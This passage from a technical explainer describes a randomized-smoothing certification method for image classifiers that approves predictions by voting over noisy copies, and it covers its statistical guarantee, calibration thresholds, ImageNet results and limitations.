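4. For a new image, choose the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies. Approve it if the confidence on one further noisy copy is above the threshold.

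The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over images. At most 5% of all future inputs will be both approved and given a label that an attack within the radius r has changed. The error rate among approved inputs can be higher. At r = 0.5 on ImageNet, the method approved 29% of images with a ResNet-50, so the guarantee alone would allow up to 17% of those approvals to be wrong.

An attack can also make approval more likely, so the threshold has to be stricter than 5% on clean images. For noise of standard deviation σ, the limit is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.41% at r = 0.5 and 0.083% at r = 0.75. The calculation also treats the future image as one possible failure, which adds 1/(n + 1) for n calibration images, or 0.2% for 500. At r = 0.75, the method needs about 1,200 calibration images to approve anything. A variant avoids this requirement by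 using thousands of noisy copies of each calibration image.

On ImageNet at r = 0.14, ProxC certified 48.53% of images with the correct label, compared with 56.08% for full smoothing, but it needed only 51 network runs per image instead of 2,000. At r = 0.5, ProxC certified 28.04% and full smoothing 47.62%, so ProxC loses much more accuracy at the larger radius. The largest LipNeXt certified 41.2% at the smaller radius, with one run per image and a guarantee for each image, but the networks differ too much for a direct comparison.

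The average can hide high error rates for particular classes, and the guarantee assumes that the clean images resemble the calibration set. An attacker who can choose which images to submit could concentrate on those where the test fails. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for uses that tolerate occasional errors, such as auditing large datasets. It can also serve as a first filter, with full smoothing applied to every image it rejects. At r = 0.14, this combination averaged 829 runs per image and approved 72.35% of images. Full smoothing alone certified slightly fewer, 70.06%, because the filter's approvals include some mistakes.
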